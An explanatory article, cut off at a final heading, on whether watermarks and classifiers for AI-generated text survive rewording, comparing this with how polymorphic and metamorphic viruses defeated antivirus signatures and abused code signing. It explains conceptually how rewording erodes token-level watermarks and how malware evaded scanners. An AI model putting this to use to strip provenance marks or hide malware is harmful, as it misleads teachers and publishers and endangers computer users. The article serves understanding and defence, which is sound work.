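# Can detection of AI-generated text and code survive deliberate rewording?

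## What does provenance detection try to establish, and how is it scored?

Provenance detection is the attempt to establish whether an AI system generated or processed a piece of text or code and, where possible, which system did. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, dates the field's start largely to 2023. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required AI providers that serve its market to mark AI-generated content, as Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of around 190 signatories of the EU's code of practice on the subject.

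In a typical case, a student asks a chatbot for a 600-word essay on the causes of the First World War, then rewords it sentence by sentence while keeping the argument. The teacher has to judge where the essay came from using only the final version, without access to the chat or the drafts. The student has replaced many of the chatbot's word choices, and it is unclear whether enough remain for anyone to identify the source.

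Sarah Fisher, a philosopher at Cardiff University, points out in an article on the news site KQ2 that a professor needs to know whether a student formulated an argument or handed in a machine's output. Publishers and readers care whether a manuscript is largely AI output. Fortune (2025) reports that heavy users of AI writing tools identify machine text accurately, and that a panel of human judges can beat automated tools in a controlled setting. But few people have this skill and individual judgments vary, so institutions with thousands of texts to check use software.

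### How a model picks its words

Most detectors exploit the way a language model generates text. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. It then picks the next token at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Anthropic's example is a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". The next word could plausibly be "overcast" or "grey", but almost certainly not "sugary". Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 40% and "overcast" 30% (the figures are invented). It then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and writes "grey" if the number is below 0.4, "overcast" if it is between 0.4 and 0.7, and something else if it is higher. Two runs of the same request can produce different words from the first draw, so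 a model's output varies even when nobody is trying to vary it.

At some positions in a text, a model has only one right continuation, such as "Mathematica" after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Researchers call the freedom a model has at a position the entropy of that position. Entropy is high in loose description and low in arithmetic, many factual statements and much computer code.

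A watermark changes how a model randomly chooses each token. It uses a secret key to replace the usual random numbers or shift the weights, so the choices look random to a reader but fit the key. Many detectors without a key use the probabilities themselves. A model mostly picks tokens near the top of its list, so machine text consists, on average, of likelier words than human text does, and a second language model can measure how likely they are. Rewording weakens both kinds of evidence. Each word that a person replaces removes a choice made with the key, and the substitute may be a word that the model would have ranked low.

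### The kinds of evidence

A *statistical watermark* is a pattern in a model's token choices that a secret key creates. Anyone who holds the right key can test a text for it. (Puccetti treats separately a relative called structural marking, which puts the pattern into the model's own parameters. It is the main option for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter.)

A *classifier* has no key and predicts from the text alone whether it is machine-written. Some are trained on large collections of labelled human and machine text, and others use the likelihood measurement just described.

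*Stored records* are copies that a provider keeps of everything its system generates. To check a passage, the provider searches these records and treats the passage as its own output if it finds a close enough match.

*Signed metadata* is a cryptographically signed record of origin attached to a file, as in the C2PA standard. The signature is valid for only one exact version of the content, and raw text pasted from a chat window has no place to store the record.

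*Evidence of the writing process* is the history of how someone created, revised and deleted words. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) treats this history as a key signal of authorship but notes that it usually goes unrecorded, so a detector has only the text itself.

Puccetti judges that no single method meets all the requirements of the EU law, partly because the requirements conflict. Durability under rewording is useful only up to a point, because a mark that survives heavy editing also survives edits that change the meaning. Someone else can then insert vile content into marked text and leave the provider with the blame. Signed metadata resists that kind of forgery but is lost when the text is copied and pasted.

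### Three questions that people run together

"Did AI write this?" can mean at least three things: whether a particular model processed the text, whether the text is machine-written at all, and who is responsible for it. Evidence that answers one of these questions may be nearly useless for answering the others.

Watermarks help establish whether a particular model processed the text. Anthropic says its key can be used only to estimate "the likelihood this was partly written by Claude". The key can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it can't detect text from other companies' models, which have different keys. Only words the model chose carry the watermark. If Claude translates an essay that a person wrote unaided, the whole translation is watermarked, because Claude chose every word. If Claude only corrects the essay's grammar, the watermark can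 appear only in the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected.

People use classifiers to tell whether a text is machine-written, but Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, find no consistent or precise definition of what researchers are trying to detect. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) sets out some possible definitions. "AI-generated" might mean that some machine-produced words remain in the final document, or that the first draft came from a machine. One writer might accept an AI outline and write every sentence, while another might develop an essay in a long dialogue with a chatbot, taking some suggestions and refusing others. A text can pass between human and AI several times before anyone submits it, and the final version does not show that history.

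Responsibility is even harder to establish from a text. *Who Wrote This?* describes a chain of increasingly strong inferences, from a passage resembling machine output, to the student having used AI, to the student having broken the rules. A detector can provide evidence for at most the start of that chain. The last step depends on what the rules allowed, which no analysis of word choice can reveal. EU law also separates origin from responsibility. Under the AI Act, as the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin. This duty does not apply, even to identical wording, if a human has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

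*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) goes further, arguing that people and AI systems now collaborate in so many ways that these detectors assume a picture of writing that is already obsolete. This is a strong objection to treating a detector's score as a measure of someone's intellectual work. It is a weaker objection to using detectors to determine whether a particular model processed a text, because that question has a factual answer however the person and the AI collaborated.

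### Why a missing mark does not show human authorship

A text without a detectable watermark may come from a person, from a model that adds no watermark, or from a model whose key the checker does not hold. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists further possibilities for its own models: the text may predate marking, be very short, or have been heavily edited, paraphrased or translated. The EU code exempts texts under 200 tokens from watermarking, on the ground that watermarks that short often lack even basic reliability.

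The absence of a provenance mark is evidence against machine authorship only to the extent that a machine-written text would have carried a mark that was still readable. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that when the company's image checker finds neither metadata nor a watermark, it gives no definitive result on whether OpenAI's systems made the image. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* makes a related point about the classroom, where a watermark does not show that the named author behaved badly and its absence does not show that they did the work.

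### How much rewording?

Output diversification means producing many versions of a text or program that differ in wording or structure but keep its meaning or function. A detector that depends on exact wording has to handle every version. The difficulty depends on how much the versions differ from the original and on what the person changing them wants to achieve, and it helps to distinguish three levels.

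*Ordinary editing* aims to improve the text, by fixing an error, cutting a paragraph or adding an example, and leaves most of the original words in place. *Casual rewording* changes the phrasing throughout, by hand or with software, for reasons unrelated to detection, such as wanting a plainer style or a version in another language. *Determined evasion* aims to defeat the detector, and the person may know something about how it works. A method can do well at one of these levels and fail at the next, so calling a detector "robust" means little without specifying the level.

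The EU code similarly distinguishes typical processing from malicious behaviour. It lists word substitution, paraphrasing and repeated translation among the "typical processing operations" that marking systems should withstand as far as is technically feasible, which is a demanding standard for text. It separately requires providers to assess resistance to malicious behaviour, such as deliberate removal of a mark.

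Puccetti suggests a more mechanical scale, which grades a method by the share of words that someone can change at random before its detection rate drops below 80%. A method counts as non-resilient if it drops below that rate when fewer than 10% of the words have changed, and the top grade goes to methods that stay above it until 40 to 50% have changed. The scale makes results easy to compare, but random changes are a poor model of deliberate rewording, so a high grade doesn't guarantee that a method will work against someone determined to evade it.

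Anthropic expects some of its watermark to survive light editing but concedes that replacing every word removes it. It adds that whether the text is still AI-generated is then debatable. Perhaps it isn't for a reader who cares about phrasing, but a teacher who wanted to know who worked out the argument would say it is.

### True positives, false positives and the 1% convention

Detectors usually give each text a score and flag those above a chosen threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of AI-generated texts that the detector flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A detector that flagged every text would have a perfect true positive rate but be useless, so the true positive rate is informative only alongside the false positive rate.

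Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate first, set the detector's threshold to match, and then report how much AI text it still catches. The most common rate in the work that Puccetti reviews is 1%, chosen on the judgment that attributing a person's writing to a machine is worse than missing machine writing. That rate is far too high for some uses. A service that checked a million human texts a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them, and Puccetti notes that busy providers may want fewer than one error in a million.

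In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and the detector has a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 80% of the AI essays at first, but its true positive rate falls to 17% once the students who used AI start rewording.

| | Before rewording (80%) | After rewording (17%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays flagged | 80 of 100 | 17 of 100 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 9 of 900 | 9 of 900 |
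| Share of flagged essays that are AI-written | 90% | 65% |
| Share of unflagged essays that are AI-written | 2.2% | 8.5% |

The detector still falsely flags nine human essays, because those essays haven't changed. The rewording raises the share of flags that are wrong from about one in ten to about one in three. Passing the detector also becomes weak evidence that a person wrote the essay. After the rewording, an essay that passes still has an 8.5% chance of being AI-written, compared with 10% for an essay picked at random.

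Both rates also depend on which texts the testers used. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) reports a test that kept the same 936 machine-written texts but varied the "human" texts they were compared with. At a 5% false positive rate, its detector caught 79% of the machine texts when the human drafts were untouched, and 52% when an AI had edited those drafts, with edit ratios of 60 to 80%. The edited drafts scored more like machine text, so keeping the false positive rate at 5% required a stricter threshold, which missed more of the machine texts. The measured detection rate therefore depends on whether heavily edited drafts count as human, which is again a problem of definition.

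The false positive rate is also unstable. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on 135,389 academic documents, each in its original and professionally edited versions. The false positive rates differed widely between detectors on the same human-written texts, and the same editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. A detector with a 1% false positive rate on its developer's test set may therefore have a different rate in a particular classroom. If the rate were 5% among the 900 honest essays above, the detector would wrongly flag 45 of them, and after the rewording it would flag only 17 of the students who had used AI.

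## How did self-changing malware defeat signature scanning, and what carries over to text?

Antivirus companies have faced a similar problem. In the late 1980s, some writers of malware (malicious software) began to make programs that looked different in every copy but did the same thing. Scanners at the time recognised programs by their exact form, so they missed the altered copies. Over the following decades, the companies tried a series of solutions, some of which lasted much longer than others. This history gives some idea of what to expect when people deliberately reword AI-generated text.

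### Signature scanning

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. The first viruses made identical copies, which were easy to find. Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, describes how antivirus companies found them in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997). An analyst took each new virus apart and looked for a signature, a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of the virus and in no other program. The antivirus program searched a computer's files for every signature on its list and reported any match.

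A signature has to be long enough that harmless programs don't contain it by chance. Sixteen bytes were usually enough for the 16-bit programs of the early PC era, though later programs could need more (Konstantinou, *Metamorphic Virus*, 2008). The scanner could also use a match to identify the virus and determine how to remove it. Analysts could make one signature cover several minor variants by having the scanner skip certain bytes or accept a fixed number of mismatches.

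Someone has to catch and analyse a virus before a scanner can recognise it, so the first victims get no protection. Signatures are also weak because they describe the form of a virus, which its author can change without changing what the virus does.

### Encrypted viruses

Cascade, in 1988, was the first virus to encrypt itself, according to the chronology in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses* (Beaucamps, 2007). An encrypted virus has a scrambled body, which carries out the virus's functions, and a short routine that unscrambles it. When a user starts an infected program, the routine decrypts the body in memory and runs it.

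Most encrypted viruses used a new key for each copy, so the body looked different every time. Nachenberg illustrates this with a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "VIRUS" becomes "WJSVT", and with a shift of two it becomes "XKTWU", so a scanner that searches for "VIRUS" finds neither.

The decryption routine had to stay unencrypted so the computer could run it, and it was the same in every copy. Analysts therefore took their signatures from the routine instead of the body. Most routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was usually enough, but signatures this short matched harmless programs more often and made it easier to mistake one virus for another. To compensate, scanners that found a suspicious routine also tried to decrypt and check the body, which often worked because most of these viruses used simple ciphers.

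### Polymorphic viruses

In 1990, the programmer Mark Washburn's family of experimental viruses, including one known as 1260, varied the decryption routine, the last part that had stayed the same in every copy. Each new copy also had a differently encrypted body. Malware of this kind is called polymorphic, and its files may contain no fixed sequence of bytes for a scanner to find.

Writing such a virus took skill until 1992, when a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine. Pearce (2003), in *Viral Polymorphism*, describes it as a small module that others could attach to their viruses to make them polymorphic. Similar engines followed, and Nachenberg writes that some could generate "billions of billions of billions" of different decryption routines.

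Scanners failed only partially. In *Hunting For Metamorphic*, Ször and Ferrie recall tests by the researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which most products missed some of the files infected through the Mutation Engine, occasionally as many as 10%. Detecting 90% of infected files is not enough, because the missed copies keep spreading. If a user replaces only the files that the scanner finds, the computer can end up full of infections that the scanner can't detect.

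The companies first wrote a separate detection program for each engine, to look for the kind of instructions that engine tended to produce. This is closer to recognising an author's style than to searching for a quotation. The work was slow, and Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* mentions days or months of effort to catch a single virus. The detection programs also produced false alarms, because the more complex engines wrote such varied routines that some resembled parts of legitimate software. It helped the companies that Dark Avenger had to distribute the engine for anyone to use it, because antivirus researchers could then obtain it too, as Pearce notes.

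A better method relied on two things a polymorphic virus could not change. Its body was identical in every copy once decrypted, and it had to decrypt itself to run. Beaucamps credits the antivirus researcher Eugene Kaspersky with working out in 1992 how to exploit this, and several companies had adopted the method by the time Nachenberg wrote. The scanner runs a suspicious program inside an emulator, a simulated computer where the program can do no harm, and periodically pauses to search the simulated memory for ordinary signatures. A polymorphic virus eventually decrypts its body there, which lets the scanner match its signature.

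Emulation made polymorphism hardly worth the effort for virus writers. Nachenberg estimates that they often spent weeks or months on a complex engine, and that a researcher with an emulator could then add detection for it in minutes or hours. In 2003, Perriot's *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* still described emulation as widely regarded as the most powerful defence against polymorphism. Nachenberg and Perriot both worked for Symantec, which sold this technology, but Beaucamps, a researcher in France, reports that most antivirus products used it.

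The main difficulty was deciding how long to emulate each program. An emulator that ran every program for five minutes would catch nearly all polymorphic viruses, but nobody would put up with the wait. One that stopped after 15 instructions would be fast but would miss any virus that began with enough pointless instructions. Since most files on most computers are clean, nearly all of this effort goes into checking uninfected programs.

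### Metamorphic viruses

A metamorphic virus rewrites its whole code in each copy while keeping its function, much as a student might reword every sentence of an essay while keeping its argument. The first techniques appeared in 1997, and the best-known examples are Evol (2000), Zmist (around the end of 2000) and MetaPHOR (2002), also called Simile. Ször and Ferrie explain that emulation alone no longer worked because even the running code of a complex metamorphic virus differs from one generation to the next. There is therefore no moment when a snapshot of memory would show the same body in every copy, as there is when a polymorphic virus has decrypted itself.

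The three viruses changed their code in different ways. Evol disguised the fixed values in its code as well as the instructions, and patterns based on those values stopped matching after the third generation. Zmist took apart the program it was infecting and inserted itself among the program's instructions, so a scanner had no obvious place to look. MetaPHOR had about 14,000 lines of low-level code, most of which, according to Pearce, only rewrote the virus.

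Each virus still had to carry out its functions, and detection moved to the points where signs of this were visible. Evol could hide its data in storage but had to reassemble it before passing it to the operating system. Ször and Ferrie describe running the virus in an emulator, stopping it at that point and reading the data. Zmist, in its encrypted form, changed the proportions of the files it infected in a recognisable way, but this was a weaker clue because legitimate compressed programs can have the same proportions.

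Lakhotia, Kapoor and Kumar (2004), in *Are Metamorphic Viruses Really Invincible?*, identify a further constraint. A metamorphic virus has to analyze and rewrite code that it has already rewritten, so it can't use any disguise that would defeat its own analysis. An analyst must first catch a copy of the virus, but can then extract the rewriting rules from it and perhaps build a tool that runs them in reverse, turning each variant back into a standard form.

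Metamorphic viruses caused less trouble than researchers feared. Konstantinou wrote in 2008 that no real metamorphic virus had appeared in the wild since 2002, and attributed their rarity to the difficulty of writing a decent engine. Beaucamps adds that many viruses using advanced techniques were buggy and easy to stop. Metamorphism was the strongest form of variation but also the rarest, at least in those years. By contrast, the equivalent for text is easy, since a language model can rewrite a whole essay in seconds.

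### Judging programs by what they do

Antivirus companies also looked for ways to catch malware no analyst had seen before. A heuristic scanner gives a program points for suspicious properties, such as code that modifies itself or searches for other programs, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. It can detect a new virus but can't identify it. It also makes more mistakes, and Konstantinou warns that users lose trust in a product that raises many false alarms.

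Behaviour monitoring tracks what a program does as it runs. Rewriting the code is not enough to evade it, because it does not examine the code's form. But few actions are malicious in every context. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Fred Cohen, who did the first theoretical work on computer viruses, gives the example of a compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's source code into a working program. A compiler that produces a new version of itself does what a virus does by Cohen's definition, but nobody wants to block it.

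Malware can also evade testing by waiting. Ször and Ferrie mention viruses that replicate only on certain days or only with an active internet connection, so a test at the wrong time won't detect the replication. Hamlen, in *Stealthy Software*, adds that some important equipment, including industrial controllers, can't run inside a monitored environment, and that attackers can compromise the monitor.

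### Vouching for publishers

Code signing identifies the publishers of legitimate software instead of trying to recognize malware. The publisher creates a private key and a matching public key, computes a short fingerprint of the finished program and signs the fingerprint with the private key. A certificate authority, a company that checks publishers' identities, issues a certificate linking the publisher's name to the public key. The user's computer can then confirm who signed the program and that nobody has altered it since.

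As with signed metadata, the signature is valid for only one exact version, so malware authors gain nothing by varying a signed program. But they can leave their own programs unsigned, and Windows often lets people install and run unsigned software. Reputation systems such as Microsoft's SmartScreen help fill this gap. SmartScreen checks downloaded programs and assesses the publisher's reputation, which new publishers with standard certificates have to build over time.

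Malware authors can also steal someone else's key. Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, included components signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese semiconductor companies. Hamlen points out that Stuxnet and its relatives hardly varied their form, so they were relatively easy to detect once someone had identified them. One relative, Flame, still operated for more than two years before anyone discovered it. Scanners can miss malware even if it hardly varies, because no signature exists for a program that nobody has examined.

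In 2017, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras published *Certified Malware*, the first systematic study of how malware obtains valid signatures. They started from antivirus reports on about 1.05 million signed malicious files and investigated a smaller set of certificates in depth. They identified 72 certificates whose keys had probably been compromised, and 27 that authorities had issued to people impersonating legitimate companies. Eight publishers confirmed that their certificates had been compromised, and five of them had not known. Signatures that did not match the file could also mislead 34 antivirus products, because of a fault in the products, not the cryptography. Security Affairs' *Malware signed with stolen Digital code-signing certificates continues to bypass security software* reports that, of 325 signed malware samples the team found, 189 had valid signatures and 136 had malformed ones.

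When a signing key is stolen, the certificate authority is supposed to revoke the certificate. Kim and his co-authors estimated that 80% of abused certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after their first use on malware. *The Broken Shield*, a 2018 follow-up study by Kim, Kwon and colleagues, found that authorities sometimes set the wrong revocation date, which left signed malware valid even after they had revoked the certificate. Some users' computers never received the revocation information and continued to accept the certificate.

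Code-signing abuse has persisted. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3.2 million signed malicious files and found that certificate authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malware. More than half of the files, though, were unwanted programs such as adware, and many others had invalid signatures that Windows would have flagged. Of some 23,000 certificates from publicly trusted authorities, the researchers could attribute 602 to a stolen key or a stolen or invented identity.

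Zhao and colleagues also found 3,484 groups of certificates in which one party had obtained several under the same name or slight variations of it. In 315 cases, malware used this variation to get past revocation. Abusers were now varying their certificates instead of their code, and a list of revoked certificates misses new variants just as a list of known byte sequences does.

### What no virus detector can do

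Cohen proved in the 1980s that virus detection is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. The proof assumes that a perfect detector exists and constructs a program that contains the detector and runs it on itself. If the detector classifies the program as a virus, the program does nothing, so it is not a virus. Otherwise, it infects other files, so it is one. Either way the detector is wrong, which contradicts the assumption.

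Running the program doesn't avoid the problem, because some programs, such as compilers, behave like viruses only when they receive particular inputs. A detector would have to judge from an input's appearance whether it will trigger the infection, and Cohen had already shown that no detector can always do this correctly.

Cohen also showed that no procedure can always decide whether two programs are equivalent versions of the same virus, a result closer to the question of provenance. If two programs each run such a procedure on the pair, then behave differently when the result is "equivalent" and alike when it is "different", either result would be wrong.

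David Chess and Steve White strengthened Cohen's main result in 2000. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024), a blog post by Juan Tapiador, compares the two results. Cohen showed that every detector gets some virus wrong, but a company might still be able to write a new detector once that virus appeared. Chess and White showed that there is a single virus that no detector can detect perfectly, even if the detector is written after the virus appears.

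In this argument, a virus is a whole family of programs that can produce one another. Each program has a replaceable part, which it fills with random code when it makes a new copy. For any detector, this random process could produce a program whose replaceable part contains that detector and runs it on the program itself. If the detector flags the program, the program stops without spreading, so it is harmless and the detector has raised a false alarm. If the detector clears the program, it spreads, and the detector has missed a virus.

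A company could still flag every program built on this pattern, which would catch every copy of the virus but also some harmless programs. Chess and White conclude that a detector without false positives isn't always possible, even for a virus the company already has. Cohen had written that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it. Chess and White's result means this is true in general only if the company accepts false alarms.

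Detection can also be possible in principle but too slow. Beaucamps cites a proof by Diomidis Spinellis that detecting polymorphic viruses of limited length is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Why antivirus software remained useful

These results rule out a detector that is right about every possible program, but customers didn't need one that good. In the same work as the proof, Cohen suggested accepting a scanner that flags some harmless programs and misses some viruses, as long as it catches a large number. The proofs also depend on unusual programs that contain the detector examining them. Real virus authors mostly reused old code and made mistakes, and a scanner that recognised the viruses in circulation was useful even if someone could in theory write a virus it would miss.

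People disagreed about whether virus writers or defenders had the advantage. Nachenberg compared months of work for the virus writer with minutes for the researcher, which favours the defenders. Beaucamps argues the opposite, because a scanner can't take over the computer it protects, while an attacker has no such limit on time or resources. He adds that a delay of a few hours is enough for a well-made virus to spread widely. Both claims can be true if they describe different stages of a virus's life. The attacker has the advantage until someone captures and analyses a sample. After that, one analyst's work protects every customer who installs the update, and the attacker has to come up with something new.

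Signature scanning works only if someone keeps analyzing new viruses. By November 1996 there were more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, the main PC operating system of the time, and a scanner with the previous year's list would have missed the new ones. Antivirus companies were therefore selling continuing updates as much as the scanner itself.

### Four expectations for text and code

The history suggests four expectations that measurements of provenance detection can confirm or contradict.

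Virus signatures worked against occasional new variants but failed when malware engines could produce endless ones automatically. Language models have made rewording just as easy, so a mark that depends on particular words should not survive thorough rewording. It may weaken more gradually than a virus signature did, because a statistical watermark spreads its evidence over hundreds of token choices, while one changed byte can be enough to break a signature. The prediction that thorough rewording defeats these marks would be wrong if one were still reliably detectable after another model had rephrased every sentence.

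*Detection works for longer when it targets something that must stay the same across versions.* Emulation kept working after signatures taken from the file failed, because a polymorphic virus had to decrypt its body to run. Inspecting Evol's data worked because the virus had to use that data. Someone rewording an essay usually wants to keep its meaning, and someone restructuring a program has to keep its function. Semantic watermarks, which tie the mark to the meaning of sentences, should therefore survive rewording better than marks in individual tokens. So should searching a provider's stored records, if the search matches by meaning.

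A valid digital signature on a program is good evidence of who published it, as long as the signing key is secure and someone revokes it if it is compromised. A missing signature might mean that the program is malware, or only that its publisher didn't take the trouble to sign it. Signed metadata on a document should likewise help honest people show where their work came from, but do little to expose someone who removes it.

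*Detectors need ongoing maintenance.* A detector's published accuracy should hold for the models and rewording tools that its developers tested. As new ones appear, even an excellent detector should become less accurate unless someone retrains or updates it. Developers can at least obtain most of the popular tools and test their detectors against them, as antivirus companies did with the Mutation Engine.

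### Where the comparison breaks

Malware has to act to do harm, and defenders want to stop that action regardless of who wrote the program. If two unrelated people write programs that destroy files, an antivirus product should block both. Provenance detection is meant to identify who or what produced a text, which can't be determined from its meaning alone. A student and a chatbot can both argue that rigid alliances turned a regional crisis into the First World War. The argument stays the same however it is reworded, but it is evidence of a machine author only if the provider put a mark into the meaning or kept a copy of the output. The second expectation is weaker for text than for malware because a detector must find something that rewording preserves and also connect it to a source.

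Reworded text also doesn't contain the tool that rewrote it. A metamorphic virus carries its rewriting engine in every copy, which is why Lakhotia and colleagues could hope to use the virus's own rules against it. The rules used to reword an essay may be in a commercial service, another language model or the student's head, and nobody can extract them from the essay.

Variation itself is also less suspicious in text than in code. A program that disguises its own code is worth a closer look, and Hamlen notes that defenders have used traces of the disguise, such as unusually random-looking data, to find malware, although legitimate compressed programs can look similar. Writers revise their work all the time, so evidence that someone has heavily reworded an essay may show only that they revised it carefully.

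A missed essay does less damage than a missed virus, which can copy itself into every other program on the computer. A detection rate that was dangerously low for the Mutation Engine could therefore still help an institution estimate how many of its students hand in AI-generated work.

It would be much less useful for deciding individual cases, because a person bears the consequences of a false alarm about text. False alarms in antivirus work also do harm. Nachenberg mentions the time and money spent finding out whether an infection is real, and Pearce warns of self-inflicted damage. But an analyst can run the suspicious program again, study it in an emulator or compare it with a clean copy from the publisher, and the antivirus company can then correct the mistake for all its customers with one update. A teacher can't run an essay again to find out who wrote it, so a wrongly flagged student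 has to argue against a score, often without any record of how they wrote the essay.

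## How does a statistical text watermark work, and what does rewording do to it?

A provider can calculate a statistical watermark's false positive rate in advance, instead of estimating it from sample essays, because human text matches the secret key only by chance. Knowing the error rate makes a detector's score easier to judge or dispute. But all the evidence for a watermark lies in individual word choices, which rewording changes.

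### The green-list watermark

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model picks each token, the software splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then nudges the model towards green:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, as usual.
2. The software puts the previous token through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. If the provider wants to keep the watermark private, a secret key goes in as well.
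3. That number determines how the software shuffles the vocabulary. A fixed share of the tokens, written γ (gamma), becomes the green list.
4. The software adds a constant, δ (delta), to the score of every green token, converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token.

In the earlier example, "The weather today was cold and", the model gives "grey" 40% and "overcast" 30%. Suppose "overcast" is green and every other candidate is red. Setting δ = 2, a typical value in the experiments, multiplies a green token's weight by about 7.4, so "overcast" rises to 76% and "grey" falls to 14%. The lists change with the preceding word, so the watermark doesn't favour "overcast" throughout the text.

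A simpler version of the scheme bans red tokens. This makes the watermark very easy to detect, but it can stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack". The nudge avoids this problem because a red token with a 99.9% probability beforehand still has a probability above 99% afterwards.

To test a text, the checker doesn't need the model. It recreates the green list at each position from the preceding token, counts the green tokens and calculates

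z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens tested, G is the number of those that are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on each green list. A person who doesn't know the lists will choose about γT green tokens by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number. So z is how many standard deviations the green count is above the number expected by chance.

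With γ = 0.25, a 200-token text without a watermark should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the checker finds 100, z is (100 − 50) / 6.1, or about 8.2. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which should wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000. In a test with γ = 0.5, this threshold caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a small model.

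The calculation treats every token as a separate draw, which isn't quite true of real writing. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that repeats the name 30 times gets 30 green tokens from one coincidence. Checkers therefore count each repeated phrase only once. Even then, some keys happen to make too many tokens in common phrases green. In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) tried 50 candidate keys for each method, kept the one that behaved most like pure chance on unwatermarked text, and confirmed the error rates on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. The false positive rate is therefore predictable only if someone has checked the key.

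### Aaronson's keyed randomness

In November 2022, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI, described a different approach in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. His scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the random numbers that the software uses to draw from them.

The key and the last few tokens determine a number between 0 and 1 for every candidate token. The software raises each number R to the power 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and picks the token with the highest result. Suppose "grey" (40%) gets 0.5, "overcast" (30%) gets 0.8 and "wet" (30%) gets 0.7. The results are 0.18, 0.48 and 0.30, so the software picks "overcast". The exponent lowers the results of unlikely tokens more, so a candidate with a probability of 1% would have needed a number above 0.99 to win.

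With this exponent, each token's chance of being chosen, averaged over all possible keys, equals the probability the model gave it, so "grey" still comes up 40% of the time. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, sets out the proof, which treats the choice as a race. Dividing −ln R by p gives each token a random finishing time, and a token with twice the probability of another is twice as likely to finish first.

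The checker recalculates the number R for each token and adds up −ln(1 − R). In human writing the numbers are effectively random, and each token contributes 1 on average. Watermarked tokens tend to contribute more because their selection favored high numbers. For example, "overcast", with an R of 0.8, contributes about 1.6.

One drawback is that the same request with the same key always produces the same text, and the model can get stuck in repetitive loops. Sander and colleagues' watermark, TextSeal, avoids this by switching at random between two keys.

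Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal in OpenAI's prototype. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, he says OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared customers would dislike watermarking and leave for a competitor. He describes Google's watermark as "extremely similar".

### SynthID-Text's tournaments

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes Google's version, SynthID-Text, which chooses each token through a knockout tournament.

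In a tournament with three rounds, the software draws eight candidate words from the model's probabilities, so a likely word can appear several times. The key and the last four tokens determine each word's score, 0 or 1, for each round. The software pairs the candidates at random, and the word with the higher first-round score in each pair advances, with ties broken at random. The four winners then compete on their second-round scores and the last two on their third-round scores, and the model writes the word that wins.

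Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Running them all in full would take more than a billion candidates per token, so the software can calculate the effect on the probabilities directly instead. To check a text, it averages the scores of the tokens that appear. Human text should average about one half, and watermarked text more.

In a single round, if "overcast" scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "overcast" wins whenever at least one of the two candidates is "overcast", which raises its chance from 30% to 51%. With other keys, "overcast" scores 0 and its chance of winning falls, and the average over all keys is still 30%. The average stays the same only when each match has two candidates. Using more strengthens the watermark but changes the average.

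The green list changes the odds of a word being chosen, while Aaronson's scheme preserves the odds and replaces only the source of randomness. SynthID-Text can do either, and Google uses the version that preserves the odds. In a live test on about 20 million Gemini responses, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates with and without the watermark differed by no more than 0.02%.

Preserving the odds protects the quality of the writing, but it doesn't make the mark harder to remove. If anything, it limits the provider's options. A provider with a green list can raise δ to put more evidence into the text before anyone edits it, though this leads to some strange word choices. A scheme that preserves the odds can only use the uncertainty the model already has.

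Researchers disagree about which of these schemes is easiest to detect. Dathathri and colleagues found SynthID-Text easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme, especially when the model had little freedom in choosing words. Fernandez and colleagues, and later Sander and colleagues, found the reverse. The ranking remains unsettled because the tests used different models and ways of scoring SynthID-Text, and each favored the testing company's own watermark or a close relative of it.

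### Why exact passages carry little signal

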